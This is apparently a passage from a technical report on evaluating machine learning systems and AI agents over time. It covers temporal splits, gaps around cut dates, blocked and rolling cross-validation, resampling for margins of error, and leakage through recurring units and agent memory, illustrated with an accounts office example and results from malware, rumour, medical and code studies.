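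*Moirae* (2026) tests a group of cooperating AI agents that judge whether an app is malware from its behaviour as it runs, with no training on older apps. A conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.5% accuracy on apps from 2017 to 61.5% on those from 2021, while the agents stayed between about 87% and 92% throughout. This fits the earlier point that an agent not fitted to old records is less tied to outdated patterns. However, the result doesn't show how the agents would have done on malware that was new to them, because their underlying models may have been trained on information about malware from those years. The agents' recall also dropped to about 77% in 2021 because some malicious behaviour never appeared while they were watching.

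Tests in date order are now common in this field. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark of 858,859 apps from 1,354 malware families, includes splits for training on older apps and testing on newer ones.

### Earlier results on rumours, moderation and recommendations

Some of the largest differences measured before 2025 were in detecting rumours on social media. In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) re-tested classifiers on four standard collections of posts. The F1 scores below, in percent, are for BERT, a small language model they trained further on each collection.

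| Collection | Posts | Random split | Split by date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 1,490 | 87.9 | 52.9 | 35.0 |
| Twitter 16 | 818 | 91.5 | 47.2 | 44.3 |
| PHEME | 5,802 | 84.8 | 73.7 | 11.1 |
| Weibo | 4,664 | 91.2 | 87.5 | 3.7 |

The post counts are for the full collections, but the researchers used only part of the two smallest. On those two, the classifier performed about as well as guessing when tested on later posts.

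Copied posts explain little of the difference. People repost a rumour with a word or two changed, and under the random split of Twitter 15, 35 of 149 test posts were nearly identical to a post in the building data, compared with 3 of 148 under the split by date. BERT classified all 35 correctly. Without them, it still got 102 of the remaining 114 posts right, or 89%, compared with 57% under the split by date. A more likely explanation is that the random split let the model learn which events were the subject of rumours, so it could recognise a post about the same event even when the wording was quite different. Removing duplicates from an archive therefore wouldn't make a random split safe.

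In Twitter 16 and Weibo, the rumours and the ordinary posts also came from different periods. A random split of such data can reward a model for recognising the period instead of the rumour. Mu and colleagues had to split each class by date separately, because a single cut-off date would have left one side with only one class. Pendlebury and colleagues warn of the same problem in malware research and require harmless and malicious apps to come from the same period.

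Comment moderation has a similar problem because the topics people argue about keep changing. Mu and colleagues cite earlier work that found lower scores on splits by date in hate speech detection and in legal, political and biomedical text. Results for recommender systems were more mixed. The inflation Hidasi and Czapp described depended on the algorithm and the length of the record.

### Leakage in published research

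Kapoor and Narayanan have kept updating their 2022 survey of leakage in published research. According to Roth, the 2023 journal version counted 294 affected papers, and an online edition listed 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. These counts don't give a rate, because the survey includes only papers in which someone looked for errors and found them. They also don't show how much of the leakage is temporal, since that is only one type in the survey's taxonomy.

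Roth sorts leakage into four classes by what determines its size. Three cover quantities estimated from the full dataset, choices made with the help of test scores, and duplicated records. The fourth, "boundary leakage", covers any split that ignores a boundary the system will face in use, such as the one between past and future or between known and new customers. Random cross-validation can't reveal boundary leakage, because shuffling mixes records from both sides of the boundary. A team can therefore follow every other rule of cross-validation and still get a score that is too high.

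### Where the difference is large

The large differences come mainly from tasks where the content needed for a correct answer keeps being replaced. New malware families and new rumours look unlike the old ones, so memorising the old ones helps a model little. Malicious PDFs kept a stable format for at least ten weeks, and detection held up. Visible change is not a reliable guide to the size of the difference, since almost everything visible about the Twitter cascades changed quickly and the random split still didn't overestimate performance.

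The time since a model's last update also affects the difference, as the monthly rebuilding of malware detectors shows. The size of the dataset may affect it too. The two smallest rumour collections had by far the largest differences, and the effect on credit card fraud shrank when Roth used all the transactions. But this evidence is weak, because the rumour collections also differed in topic, period and language, and the full fraud comparison included a control for size.

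None of these datasets records an office agent at work. Business process logs come closer, but they have their own complications. Based on the results so far, an agent that handles routine invoices under stable rules would probably show a small difference, while one that looks for fraud could show a large one because fraudsters adapt.

Rankings can change too, although the best model often stays the same. The cascade and rumour studies tested several models on eight records in total. BERTweet and ERNIE are BERT-like language models trained on social media text.

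| Record | Best on the random split | Best on the split by date |
|---|---|---|
| Physics citations | CasFlow | CasTemp |
| Twitter hashtags | CasTemp | CasTemp |
| Weibo posts | CasTemp | CasTemp |
| Taobao promotions | CasTemp | CasTemp |
| Rumours, Twitter 15 | BERTweet | BERTweet |
| Rumours, Twitter 16 | BERT | Logistic regression |
| Rumours, PHEME | BERTweet | BERT |
| Rumours, Weibo | ERNIE | ERNIE |

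The winner changed on three of the eight, and in two of those cases the original lead was very narrow. On the random split, CasFlow had beaten CasTemp on the citations with an error of 1.058 against 1.066, and BERTweet had beaten BERT by 85.0 to 84.8 on PHEME. On Twitter 16, the new winner led by 48.7 to 47.2, well within the variation between runs. The citation result is more substantial, because CasTemp's error on the temporal split was 20% lower than the next model's. However, CasTemp is Peng and colleagues' own model, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

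The choice of score can also change which model performs better. When Roth compared two standard models on 100 datasets using six common measures, the better model depended on the measure for 31% of the datasets. In malware detection, the result depended on the length of the test period. DREBIN and the neural network performed about equally in cross-validation. The network was ahead in the two-year temporal test by Pendlebury and colleagues, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.58, but the two were level again over the four years that Kan and colleagues tested.

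## Ways to split by date and what forecasting research found

Moving the cut date by a year changed which malware detector looked best. So a team that tests by date still has to decide how many cut dates to use and which records to leave out around them. Forecasters have worked on these questions for decades. In a guide to evaluating forecasts, Hewamalage and colleagues trace descriptions of tests with a moving cut date back to 1972.

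### Four procedures on one calendar

Take the accounts office's ten months of logs again, in which the correct action for mid-sized invoices changes at the start of month 9. With a single cut date, the office builds the system on months 1 to 8 and scores it on months 9 and 10. A rolling test moves the cut date forward step by step:

1. Build the system on months 1 to 3 and score it on month 4.
2. Add month 4 to the building data, rebuild the system and score it on month 5.
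3. Continue in the same way until month 10 has served as the test.

Here the building data form a growing window, because the office keeps every month. With a fixed window, the office drops the oldest month whenever it adds a new one, so it builds on months 1 to 3, then 2 to 4, and so on until months 7 to 9.

Blocked cross-validation works like ordinary cross-validation, except that the office divides the log into, say, five blocks of two months instead of shuffling the records. When it tests on months 5 and 6, it builds the system on months 1 to 4 and 7 to 10. Records from the same day stay together, so a system gains much less from having seen a test record's neighbours. But in four of the five tests, the data used to build the system includes records from after the test period.

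The simple rule from the earlier example, which picks the commonest past action, would score as follows:

| Procedure | Building data, then test data | Score of the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Single cut date | Months 1–8, then 9–10 | 71.25% |
| Rolling test, growing window | 1–3, then 4; 1–4, then 5; and so on to 1–9, then 10 | 96.25% in each of months 4–8, 71.25% in months 9 and 10 |
| Rolling test, fixed window | 1–3, then 4; 2–4, then 5; and so on to 7–9, then 10 | The same |
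| Blocked cross-validation | All other months, then 1–2; all other months, then 3–4; and so on | 96.25% on the first four blocks, 71.25% on the last |

Blocked cross-validation averages 91.25%, the same as the random holdout, because the rule ignores dates and both tests cover the same ten months. The rolling tests average 89.1%. Neither average is a good forecast for month 11, when the rule will score 71.25% if the office builds it on the whole log. The monthly scores are more useful because they show when the rule stopped working. But they don't show that accuracy would recover in month 11 if the office used a three-month window, because the log ends too early to test this.

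Most practitioners prefer a growing window, especially when the record is short, according to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of combined forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues think a fixed window may help machine learning models that can't tell old records from new ones. They also suggest starting with a growing window and switching to a fixed one later. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting software, recommends whichever setting best mimics deployment, with test periods as long as the forecasts the company needs. By that rule, an office that plans to rebuild its agent every quarter should test each version over a whole quarter.

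The office also has to decide what happens to the system between steps. Tashman (2000) distinguished updating a forecasting model (feeding it new data as input) from recalibrating it (re-estimating its coefficients). An agent can combine the two. If the office will add new cases to the search index every night but repeat fine-tuning only once a year, the rolling test should follow the same schedule.

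Tashman concluded that a moving cut date, recalibration and several test periods make tests on a single series more efficient and reliable. The software guide *Rolling Origin* points out that with only one cut date, an outlier or a sudden change of level can make a poor model beat a more suitable one.

A team can also score one system on both a random and a temporal holdout. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, did this for software that screens out false alarms in circuit board inspection. They built each model on a random 80% of the first half of the record, scored it on the other 20%, and then scored it on five consecutive slices of the second half, each as large as the random holdout. A lower score on the later slices can't be due to the model being built on less data, because the same model is scored throughout.

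### How long the gap should be

A gap is a period around the cut date whose records the team leaves out. The team needs it because most records contain information from more than one day. An invoice dated 1 June may carry a dispute rate computed over the previous 90 days, and the office may not learn until July whether the supplier disputed the payment.

*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) gives the minimum gap between the training records and the test period. If an outcome takes time H to become known, a system that starts work at time t can only have learned from records dated t − H or earlier. Without a gap of H, even a rolling test uses outcomes that nobody knew on the cut date. Cases still open on that date have no outcome and need separate rules.

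To remove all overlap, the gap also has to cover the inputs. Let w be the longest period that any input looks back over, and h the delay before the outcome is known. A building record from day b then draws on days b − w to b + h, and a test record from a later day t draws on days t − w to t + h. The two stretches are separate if t − w > b + h, so the gap g must satisfy

g > w + h.

The same condition applies on the other side of a test block in blocked cross-validation, where the building records come later.

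*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), which covers rare events in financial markets, adds a third term to the gap for the time it takes to confirm that an event has begun. The inputs look back over 60 trading days, the forecast covers 20 and confirmation takes 7, so the gap has to be about 87 trading days. The researchers used 140 to be safe.

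Suppose the accounts office uses 90-day dispute rates, suppliers have 30 days to dispute a payment, and staff take up to 5 days to log the dispute. The full gap is then more than 125 days, or about four of the ten months. If the office can't spare that much data, it should at least keep the 35 days it can take to learn the outcomes, since a shorter gap would let information from the future into the building data. The other 90 days are more of a precaution in a rolling test, because an agent at work will also compute dispute rates partly from the months it was built on. They matter more in blocked cross-validation, where the office also builds the system on invoices from after the test block. The dispute rate for an invoice from just after the block includes the outcomes of the test invoices.

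Some researchers set the gap to the longer of the look-back and the outcome delay instead of their sum. *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark of long time series, uses a gap of 168 hours, which is also its longest look-back and its longest outcome delay. This keeps the test inputs out of the building period and the building outcomes out of the test period, although those inputs and outcomes can still cover some of the same hours within the gap.

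Racine (2000) introduced blocked cross-validation with a gap on both sides in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection*, for data without drift. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) divides its record into six equal intervals, tests on each in turn, and removes five days of data before and after the test interval. It notes the drawback that some tests use data from before the period used to build the model.

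The exact length of the gap between training and test data does not always matter much. *Advance warning of γ-ray blazar flares from Fermi-LAT light curves* (2026), which forecasts outbursts from distant galaxies, used a 42-day gap even though one of its forecasts had a horizon of 90 days. Longer gaps changed the AUC by at most about 1%.

### When ordinary cross-validation is valid for a sequence

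Random splits can be valid for some forecasting models. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (2018) that ordinary K-fold cross-validation can be valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict the next value of a series only from its own past values. This requires the model's errors to be uncorrelated.

A time series can be written as a table in which each row holds the last few values and the value that followed. If the model has captured everything about the next value that can be predicted from past values, only new noise is left in each row. Other rows don't help predict that noise, so it makes little difference whether they come from before or after the test row. In simulations by Bergmeir and colleagues, K-fold cross-validation compared well with a test on the end of the series.

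Hewamalage and colleagues add two limits. The series must be stationary, meaning that its average, its variability and the correlations between its values don't change over time. The method also doesn't suit models that carry an internal state forward through the series, such as recurrent neural networks, because a random split leaves gaps in the sequence.

An analyst can check the condition on errors with the function described in R Documentation's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, which runs the cross-validation and then tests the errors for correlation over time. If the test finds any, the cross-validated error may be too low, and the documentation advises against using it. The accounts office would meet neither condition. Its log isn't stationary, because the approval limit changes, and in the example of the two managers who draw lots, a model's errors would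 be correlated within each day.

Uncorrelated errors may still not be quite enough. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, considers a series in which each value depends on the one before:

y_i = ρ y_(i−1) + ε_i,

where ε_i is noise that nobody can predict from earlier noise. Suppose the analyst leaves out observation i and estimates ρ from the rest. The noise ε_i has already affected y_i, which in turn affected y_(i+1) and every later value. The estimate of ρ therefore depends slightly on the noise in the observation it is supposed to predict. If the model's prediction for observation i is μ̃_i, the average squared error in cross-validation contains the term

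−2 × average of (μ̃_i × ε_i),

and in a finite record the expected value of this term is generally not zero. It is the same kind of covariance that Yuval and Rosset's formula corrects for.

The term can differ between models, so it can also change which model wins. It disappears as the record grows, and its expected value is zero for the last observation because no later values carry that observation's noise into the estimate. Lusompa proves that the bias exists but doesn't measure its size, so it may be small in a long record. Lusompa suggests block methods for analysts concerned about the bias.

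### Which estimates came closest to the later error

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared 11 procedures for estimating a model's error. They applied each procedure to the first 70% of each time series, then retrained the model on all of that 70% and measured its actual error on the remaining 30%. They ranked the procedures by how close their estimates came to the actual error.

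Half of the 62 real series were stationary. On those, ordinary shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank. On the others it was one of the worst procedures, and the two best were a single cut date and a "repeated holdout", which uses ten randomly chosen cut dates. For each date, the researchers built the model on a stretch before the cut equal to 60% of the data and tested it on the next 10%.

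In 2020 the three researchers published a larger comparison, with 174 real series, that did not reproduce the good result for shuffled cross-validation. On the 97 stationary series, blocked cross-validation ranked best and shuffled cross-validation was among the worst. On the 77 non-stationary series, the repeated holdout ranked first and shuffled cross-validation last. Shuffled cross-validation also tended to underestimate the error, whereas most other procedures overestimated it.

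This is consistent with the result from Bergmeir and colleagues, which requires a model with uncorrelated errors. Errors can be correlated even when the series is stationary, because a model can miss stable patterns. An analyst who is unsure whether the errors are uncorrelated loses little by keeping neighbouring records together.

In the larger comparison, several cut dates also gave better estimates than one, on both kinds of series. Among the rolling tests, a growing window did better than either a fixed window or a growing window with a gap. However, the gap took up a whole block of data, and the models predicted only the next value, so there was little delay for a gap to cover. These results are average ranks, which don't show how large the differences were, and the best procedure varied a lot between series.

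Hewamalage and colleagues object that the models in the 2020 comparison had no special way to handle drift, and that validation is of limited use for a model that forecasts badly anyway. If the drift is a regular trend or season, an analyst can remove it and cross-validate the model on what remains. But if the series changes abruptly after the record ends, as it would with a new approval limit, every procedure will miss the change, including a rolling test.

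A method can estimate a model's error well and still be poor at choosing between models. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) studied models that learn from many series at once, and compared splitting by time with leaving out whole series. Splitting by time gave the most accurate error estimates, but about 32% of them were too optimistic, a larger share than with leaving out series. All the procedures were poor at finding the best of ten models, picking it between 15% and 36% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice.

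### What a temporal holdout costs

Splitting the data at a single date tests an agent on only one period. An office that tests on November and December mostly learns how its agent handles the end of the year. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) recommends holding out a full year if possible, so that the test includes every season. Few offices with a short archive can do that and still have enough data left to build the agent.

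A rolling test covers more months, but it builds its first systems from little data, so the average score can be lower than that of a system built on the whole log. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* describes this as a trade-off between the amount of building data, the share of the record that gets tested, and keeping records in time order. In the accounts office, the rolling test keeps records in time order, but it builds its first system on three months and never tests on those months. Blocked cross-validation tests on all ten months and always builds on eight, but it uses later records to predict earlier ones.

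If the office rebuilds the agent before launch, the tested version is also older than the deployed one. A rolling test gives some idea of how the rebuilt version will perform, because it shows how each earlier rebuild affected the next month's score.

Reusing the same late period to choose between options can also inflate the reported accuracy. Suppose the office tries 20 prompts on the same 200 late invoices, and all of them are really 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 85% by luck. In practice, prompts tend to fail on the same invoices, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Splitting by date doesn't prevent this, because the office has fitted the prompt to the late period. The same happens if it tries several window lengths and reports only the best result. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* advises making such choices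 with date-ordered tests inside the building period and using the final test period only once.

### Choosing settings inside the building period

Cai and Ye tested whether these inner tests need to be in date order. A team training a neural network usually sets aside part of the building data as a validation set, which it uses to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Many teams use the latest part to imitate the final test. If the office has months 1 to 8 available before the final test, it might train on months 1 to 6 and validate on months 7 and 8.

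Cai and Ye used this arrangement as their baseline and compared it with two alternatives across 11 methods. The first was a random split of the same data. The second was a split by date that reversed the baseline's order, so the office would train on months 3 to 8 and validate on months 1 and 2.

The random split improved the final results by 2.17% on average and the reversed split by 2.18%. Most of the gain probably comes from training on the most recent months, which both splits allow. In separate experiments, closing the time lag between training and test data produced the 1.62% gain reported earlier, and making the distance from training to validation data more like the distance from training to test data produced a 0.59% gain.

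The two alternatives differed much more in stability. The standard deviation of the scores rose by an average of 154% with the random split and 17% with the reversed one. With the random split, it rose by 616% for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, but by less than 2% for three of the neural networks. The random split was less stable than the reversed one for eight of the 11 methods. A team that uses the random split could train the system several times and check how much the result varies.

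Cai and Ye state that the reversed split depends on the data changing at a roughly even rate. Their benchmark came close to this, with gradual trends and regular cycles. An abrupt rule change breaks the assumption. If the office chooses settings on months 1 and 2 for an agent it will deploy after month 10, it will favour settings that suit the old approval limit.

### Why the number of periods limits certainty

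A test on 6,000 invoices can be much less certain than its size suggests if all of them come from six months. Suppose the agent's true success rate varies from month to month around a long-run average p, with a standard deviation of τ. For a test with n tasks in each of M months, the variance of the average score is about

τ²/M + p(1 − p)/(M × n).

The first term depends only on the number of months. With p = 80%, τ = 5 percentage points, and 1,000 tasks in each of six months, the standard error is 2.1 points. Treating the 6,000 tasks as independent gives 0.5 points. Ten times as many tasks per month would reduce it only from 2.11 to 2.05 points, but spreading the original 6,000 tasks over 24 months would reduce it to 1.1.

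These figures are for the long-run average. The score in any one future month is less certain, because that month will differ from the average by around 5 points. The formula also assumes that the months vary independently around a fixed average. Drift violates that assumption, so the formula understates the uncertainty.

Adding more cut dates to the same record doesn't solve the problem. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* points out that scores from a growing window are not independent, because every system learns from the same early months. The study also used separate blocks, training on the first 90% of each and testing on the rest. No two tests then share data, but each system has much less data to learn from.

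Test periods can also overlap. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested forecasting models on 1,000 monthly series, with up to three cut dates per series and 2,932 test windows. Each window lasted 18 months, but the cut dates were 12 months apart, so neighbouring windows shared six months. The researchers averaged the errors within each series and ran their statistical tests across series instead of windows.

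Block resampling takes the dependence into account when a team calculates a margin of error:

1. Divide the test period into blocks that are longer than the time over which outcomes affect each other, such as weeks or months.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Keep all the tasks in each block together.
3. Calculate the score on the drawn blocks.
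4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the scores is the interval.

Suppose an agent scores 82%, 79%, 84%, 81%, 66% and 70% over six months, with 1,000 tasks in each month. The average is 77%. Resampling whole months gives an interval of roughly 72% to 82%, while resampling single tasks gives about 76% to 78%. Even the wider interval is somewhat too narrow, because resampling only six months underestimates the standard error by about 9%. Resampling months also treats them as interchangeable, although the last two look like the start of a decline.

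Blocks need to be long enough to keep related records together, but short enough to leave enough blocks to draw from. In the study of galaxy outbursts, the test period had 172 windows of about a week each. The researchers chose blocks of nine windows, which gives about 19 blocks. Blocks as long as the 90-day forecast would have given about 13 blocks.

To compare two agents, the office should use the same drawn blocks for both and calculate the difference between them for each draw. With very few periods, it can instead count how many each agent wins. If two agents are equally good and the months are independent, a given agent has a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of winning all five months of a test, or 1 in 16 if the test has four months. The number of invoices in each month doesn't change these odds.

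## Customers, machines and files that appear on both sides of the date

A cut date splits the invoices in the office's log, but most suppliers send invoices both before and after it. Each supplier is a unit, meaning a person, machine, loan or other entity that produces several records. A system can score well on a later invoice because it has learned how that supplier's earlier invoices turned out.

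Suppose a cleaning firm overcharged the office every month last year. A model can learn the firm's bank account number and flag everything the firm sends, without learning what an inflated invoice looks like. That is useful if the office keeps dealing with the firm, but not if it takes over the accounts of another company whose suppliers are new. If the model is right on 95% of invoices from known suppliers and 75% of those from new ones, and nine in ten test invoices come from known suppliers, it scores 93% on the temporal holdout. That score is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the office's own invoices, but it is 18 points too high for the other company's.

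Medical researchers disagreed in 2017 over whether to keep all of one person's records on the same side of a split. As *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) recounts, Saeb and colleagues showed that putting them on both sides can make a diagnostic model's error look far too low, because the model identifies people instead of the disease. Little and colleagues replied that splitting by person can violate the assumptions of cross-validation and make the error look too high. The paper proposes a check that shuffles the diagnoses among people but keeps all of one person's records under the same diagnosis. If a classifier trained on the shuffled diagnoses still does better than chance on a split by record, it must be recognising people.

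Hendel (2026) says in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* that whether the same units (customers, machines or files) should appear on both sides of the date depends on how the system will be used. A system meant for new units needs to be tested on units it has never seen, while one meant for known units can learn from their past, as long as it uses only what was available before each prediction.

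### Two audits of recognisable records

Hendel also measured how recognisable units are, using seven public datasets that cover intensive care patients, hard drives, mortgages, ships, online students and wind turbines. The identity audit works like this for hard drives:

1. Take one drive's readings on 1 March.
2. Pair them with the same drive's readings on 1 May, and separately with another drive's readings on 1 May.
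3. Train a classifier to tell same-drive pairs from different-drive pairs.
4. Score it on pairs from drives that it has not seen.

Both kinds of pair have the same dates, so a classifier can't use the dates to tell them apart. In the timing audit, a classifier gets two records from one unit and predicts which came first. Both audits use only units with no recorded failure, default or other event, and both have an expected AUC of 0.5 if the records contain no information about the kind of pair or the order of the records.

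The identity AUC was 1.000 for drives and mortgages, 0.955 for ships and 0.660 for students. To check whether the classifier identified individuals or only types, Hendel repeated the audit, choosing the different unit from the five most similar ones available. The AUC stayed high for drives (0.993) and mortgages (0.998) but fell to 0.542 for students, so the classifier had mostly identified the kind of student. Timing was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.834 for mortgages (whose balances shrink on schedule), 0.718 for intensive care, 0.598 for drives and close to chance for the rest.

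A model can recognise units from unexpected details. In intensive care, the number of times staff took each measurement in the past six hours gave an identity AUC of 0.879, without any of the measured values. A model may therefore still recognise suppliers after an office deletes their names from its log.

### How much familiarity adds to a score

Recognising a unit raises a model's score only if it helps with the prediction. To measure this effect, Hendel trained two models and scored them on the same test records. The first was trained only on records from other units. For the second, Hendel replaced some of those training records with further records from the test units, keeping the numbers of positive and negative examples the same. The difference in AUC therefore can't come from easier test records or more training data.

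| Records | Built on other units only | Built partly on the test units | Difference | Difference with a cut date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drives | 0.867 | 0.913 | +0.045 | +0.041 |
| Mortgages | 0.886 | 0.947 | +0.061 | +0.043 |
| Ships | 0.865 | 0.884 | +0.019 | +0.014 |
| Online students | 0.586 | 0.588 | +0.002 | No calendar dates |

Hendel calculated the differences before rounding. For the last column, the models were trained on the first 80% of the timeline and tested only on later records. 95% of drives and 75% of mortgages had records both before and after that cutoff, and familiarity still added 0.041 for drives and 0.043 for mortgages. When Hendel also left out the records between the 70th and 90th percentiles of the timeline, the difference fell to 0.032 for mortgages and 0.019 for drives, and the range for drives included zero.

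The labels in this experiment probably make the effect of familiarity larger than it would be in use. Every record of a drive that ever failed is labelled positive, even records from long before the failure. If a drive was running at the cut date and failed later, its records in the building data are therefore already labelled positive, although nobody would have known on the cut date that it would fail. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of this hindsight from the benefit of recognising the drive.

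### Sepsis and the order of a patient's hours

The task in Hendel's forecasting experiment is to predict whether an intensive care patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 12 hours, so the labels are tied to a moment in time. Staff don't take every measurement every hour, and one common way to fill the gaps is to carry the patient's last value forward.

| Treatment of missing values | AUC, patients shared with the building data | AUC, new patients |
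|---|---|---|
| Carry the last value forward | 0.887 | 0.740 |
| Estimate it by regression | 0.808 | 0.734 |
| Leave it blank | 0.724 | 0.694 |

When a patient's hours were divided at random between building and testing, carrying values forward seemed to improve the AUC by 0.163. On new patients, it improved the AUC by only 0.046. Repeated values make a patient's hours easy to link, and the identity AUC rose from 0.916 to 0.993 when Hendel carried values forward. The shared-patient test could also mislead a team about which method is best. Carrying forward scored 0.079 higher than regression on that test, but the two were almost level on new patients. In a second intensive care dataset, with death in hospital as the outcome, carrying values forward appeared to improve the AUC by 0.150 with shared patients and 0.068 with new ones.

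The inflation disappeared when Hendel split each patient's stay chronologically. The test used the later part of a stay, and the model could learn from that patient's earlier hours only if their 12-hour outcome was already known. Familiarity then changed the AUC by −0.007 with values carried forward, compared with +0.151 when the hours were split at random. None of the four treatments Hendel tested this way showed a positive average difference.

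This doesn't prove that date order always removes the problem. None of the usable earlier hours had a sepsis outcome, so the model had no earlier case of sepsis in the same patient to learn from. Only 805 of the 1,305 test patients contributed any earlier hours. If a supplier disputes invoices every quarter, however, its past outcomes do help predict the next one.

Timing accounted for much of the sepsis score too. A model that used only the hour of the stay and the number of measurements reached 0.761 on new patients, and adding the clinical values raised this to 0.779. The office could run a similar check by comparing its system with one that uses only dates and record counts.

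A model can also predict better for people whose other recordings it was trained on, even when no raw data overlap. Subramanian (2026), in *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, predicted the forces under people's feet a fraction of a second ahead as they walked. One neural network's error, as a share of the data's variance, was 0.1227 when neighbouring stretches of a recording could fall on both sides of the split, 0.1393 with no shared data, and 0.1961 on new people. Among 54 people with several recordings, including another recording of the same person in the training data cut the error from 0.2177 to 0.1556. A clinic could get this benefit with returning patients, as long as the other recording was made before the one being predicted.

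### Lines of code written together

The unit whose overlap across the date causes trouble isn't always the obvious one. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) studied 32.5 million lines of code from 120 projects and tried to predict which lines would be removed, either with their file or in a large edit. The measure was concordance, the share of pairs of lines that the model ranks in the right order of survival. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.5.

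An early version of the model predicted deletion within 90 days with an AUC of 0.92, which Gurov found too good to believe. The test had kept every file whole, but programmers save changes in commits, and one commit often adds lines to many files. Gurov then kept the model and the six-month period of the lines fixed and changed only the split:

| Split | Concordance for removal |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
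| By commit or directory | About 0.75 |
| Forward in time | 0.72 |

No feature used information from after the line was written. But lines from the same commit share their context and often their outcome, and the split by file put such lines in both the training and test sets. The effect remained when lines were ranked only against others in the same project, with a concordance of 0.71 for the split by file and 0.61 for the split forward in time. The 0.72 was also the best result from five cut dates. The worst was 0.55, and the results varied with which projects happened to be removing code. A split by whole project gave the lowest scores of all, but it tests something different, which is how the model would do on projects it has never seen.

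Splitting by date solved most of this problem for commits, because each commit happens at one moment and falls on one side of the date. A hard drive runs for years, so its data can end up on both sides. An office log contains both kinds of unit, such as a batch of invoices scanned together and a supplier with a ten-year history. It may also contain many cases that begin with identical steps.

### Agents that remember customers and repositories

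An agent with memory is meant to recognise units it has seen before. It might note that a customer wants refunds as store credit, or that a repository (a project's stored code and history) needs a certain test command. The agent can legitimately use such a note in a test if the customer or repository will appear again after deployment and if the whole note, including any outcome it records, was available when the task arrived. If the note records how someone later resolved the test task, using it is leakage.

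The delay before outcomes are known also limits what the agent's memory should contain in a backtest. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system* assumes that card fraud becomes known after one week, but warns that some cases stay hidden for months. On each simulated day, the agent's memory should show the previous day's payments as unresolved, even if the archive now marks them as fraud.

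*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built memory from earlier tasks in the same repository. It included a past change only if that change was finished before the one that solved the test task was opened. It also excluded near-duplicate fixes and anything that directly revealed the solution. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) uses similar filters. These filters suit research on whether an agent can learn from experience, but they can be stricter than a deployment test needs, because a deployed agent could have looked up a near-identical fix that already existed when the task arrived.

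Memory of a known repository can hurt an agent as well as help it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the best memory system raised the success rate from 35.3% to 42.6% on 133 tasks that the agent usually failed. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, success fell from 94.0% to an average of 93.5% across five memory systems when the history included unrelated work. In many of the failures, the agent followed an old solution without checking that it applied.

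The damage is greater when the remembered facts have changed. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents succeeded on 97–100% of tasks that depended on earlier experience when that experience was still valid. When it was out of date, their success rate was 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. A known supplier that has just changed its bank details may therefore be riskier for an agent than a new one. *DynamicMem* (2026) tests for this with checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the memory can read only the user's earlier logs, and the correct answer is the user's situation on that date.

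Some memory consists of general lessons that don't depend on a particular customer, machine or file. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer service agent with lessons from past tasks. The agent completed 76.4% of tasks without memory, 86.6% of the tasks its lessons came from, and 85.1% of separate tasks in the same line of business. Each memory used on the separate tasks drew on only half the tasks, which may explain part of the 1.5-point difference between the last two results.

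*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports less consistent results for written skills that agents revise after practice. Of 21 skills that improved results on the practice tasks, five kept the whole gain on new tasks, 13 kept part and three kept none. The skills that carried over badly often contained details of particular tasks, such as column names. But on a medical benchmark whose test tasks came from new specialties, agents did better with any of the skills than without one, so what an agent has learned can still help with unfamiliar units.

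### A two-way split for later and new units

A two-way split separates the test by date and by unit. For credit models, Stein, in *Benchmarking default prediction models*, described a validation method designed to withstand changes in both the period and the firms in the sample. The accounts office could set up its own version as follows:

1. Choose 20% of suppliers at random and remove all their records from everything that shapes the agent, including its memory, search index and worked examples.
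2. Build the agent on the other suppliers' records up to the cut date.
3. Test it on invoices after the cut date, with separate scores for the two groups of suppliers.

| | Up to the cut date | After the cut date |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers used for building | Building data | Score for known suppliers |
| Suppliers set aside | Left out | Score for new suppliers |

The set-aside suppliers stand in for new ones, but they may be larger or more settled than suppliers who are actually new. The office should therefore also report results for suppliers whose first invoice arrived after the cut date. Many existing tests could report new cases separately without collecting more data. For example, *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2024) predicts defaults a year ahead for each year from 2008 to 2022, and its test sets mix new loans with older ones that were already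 in the data used to build the model. Peng and colleagues also keep known users in their temporal test, because long-standing users appear in both periods in real use, and they run a separate test on new users.

The two scores can favour different systems. In *BehaviorMem* (2026), which tests memory of shoppers, one memory system was better at recalling established interests and another at predicting interest in new product categories. An office that expects a share q of its invoices to come from new suppliers can combine its scores as

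expected score = (1 − q) × score for known suppliers + q × score for new suppliers.

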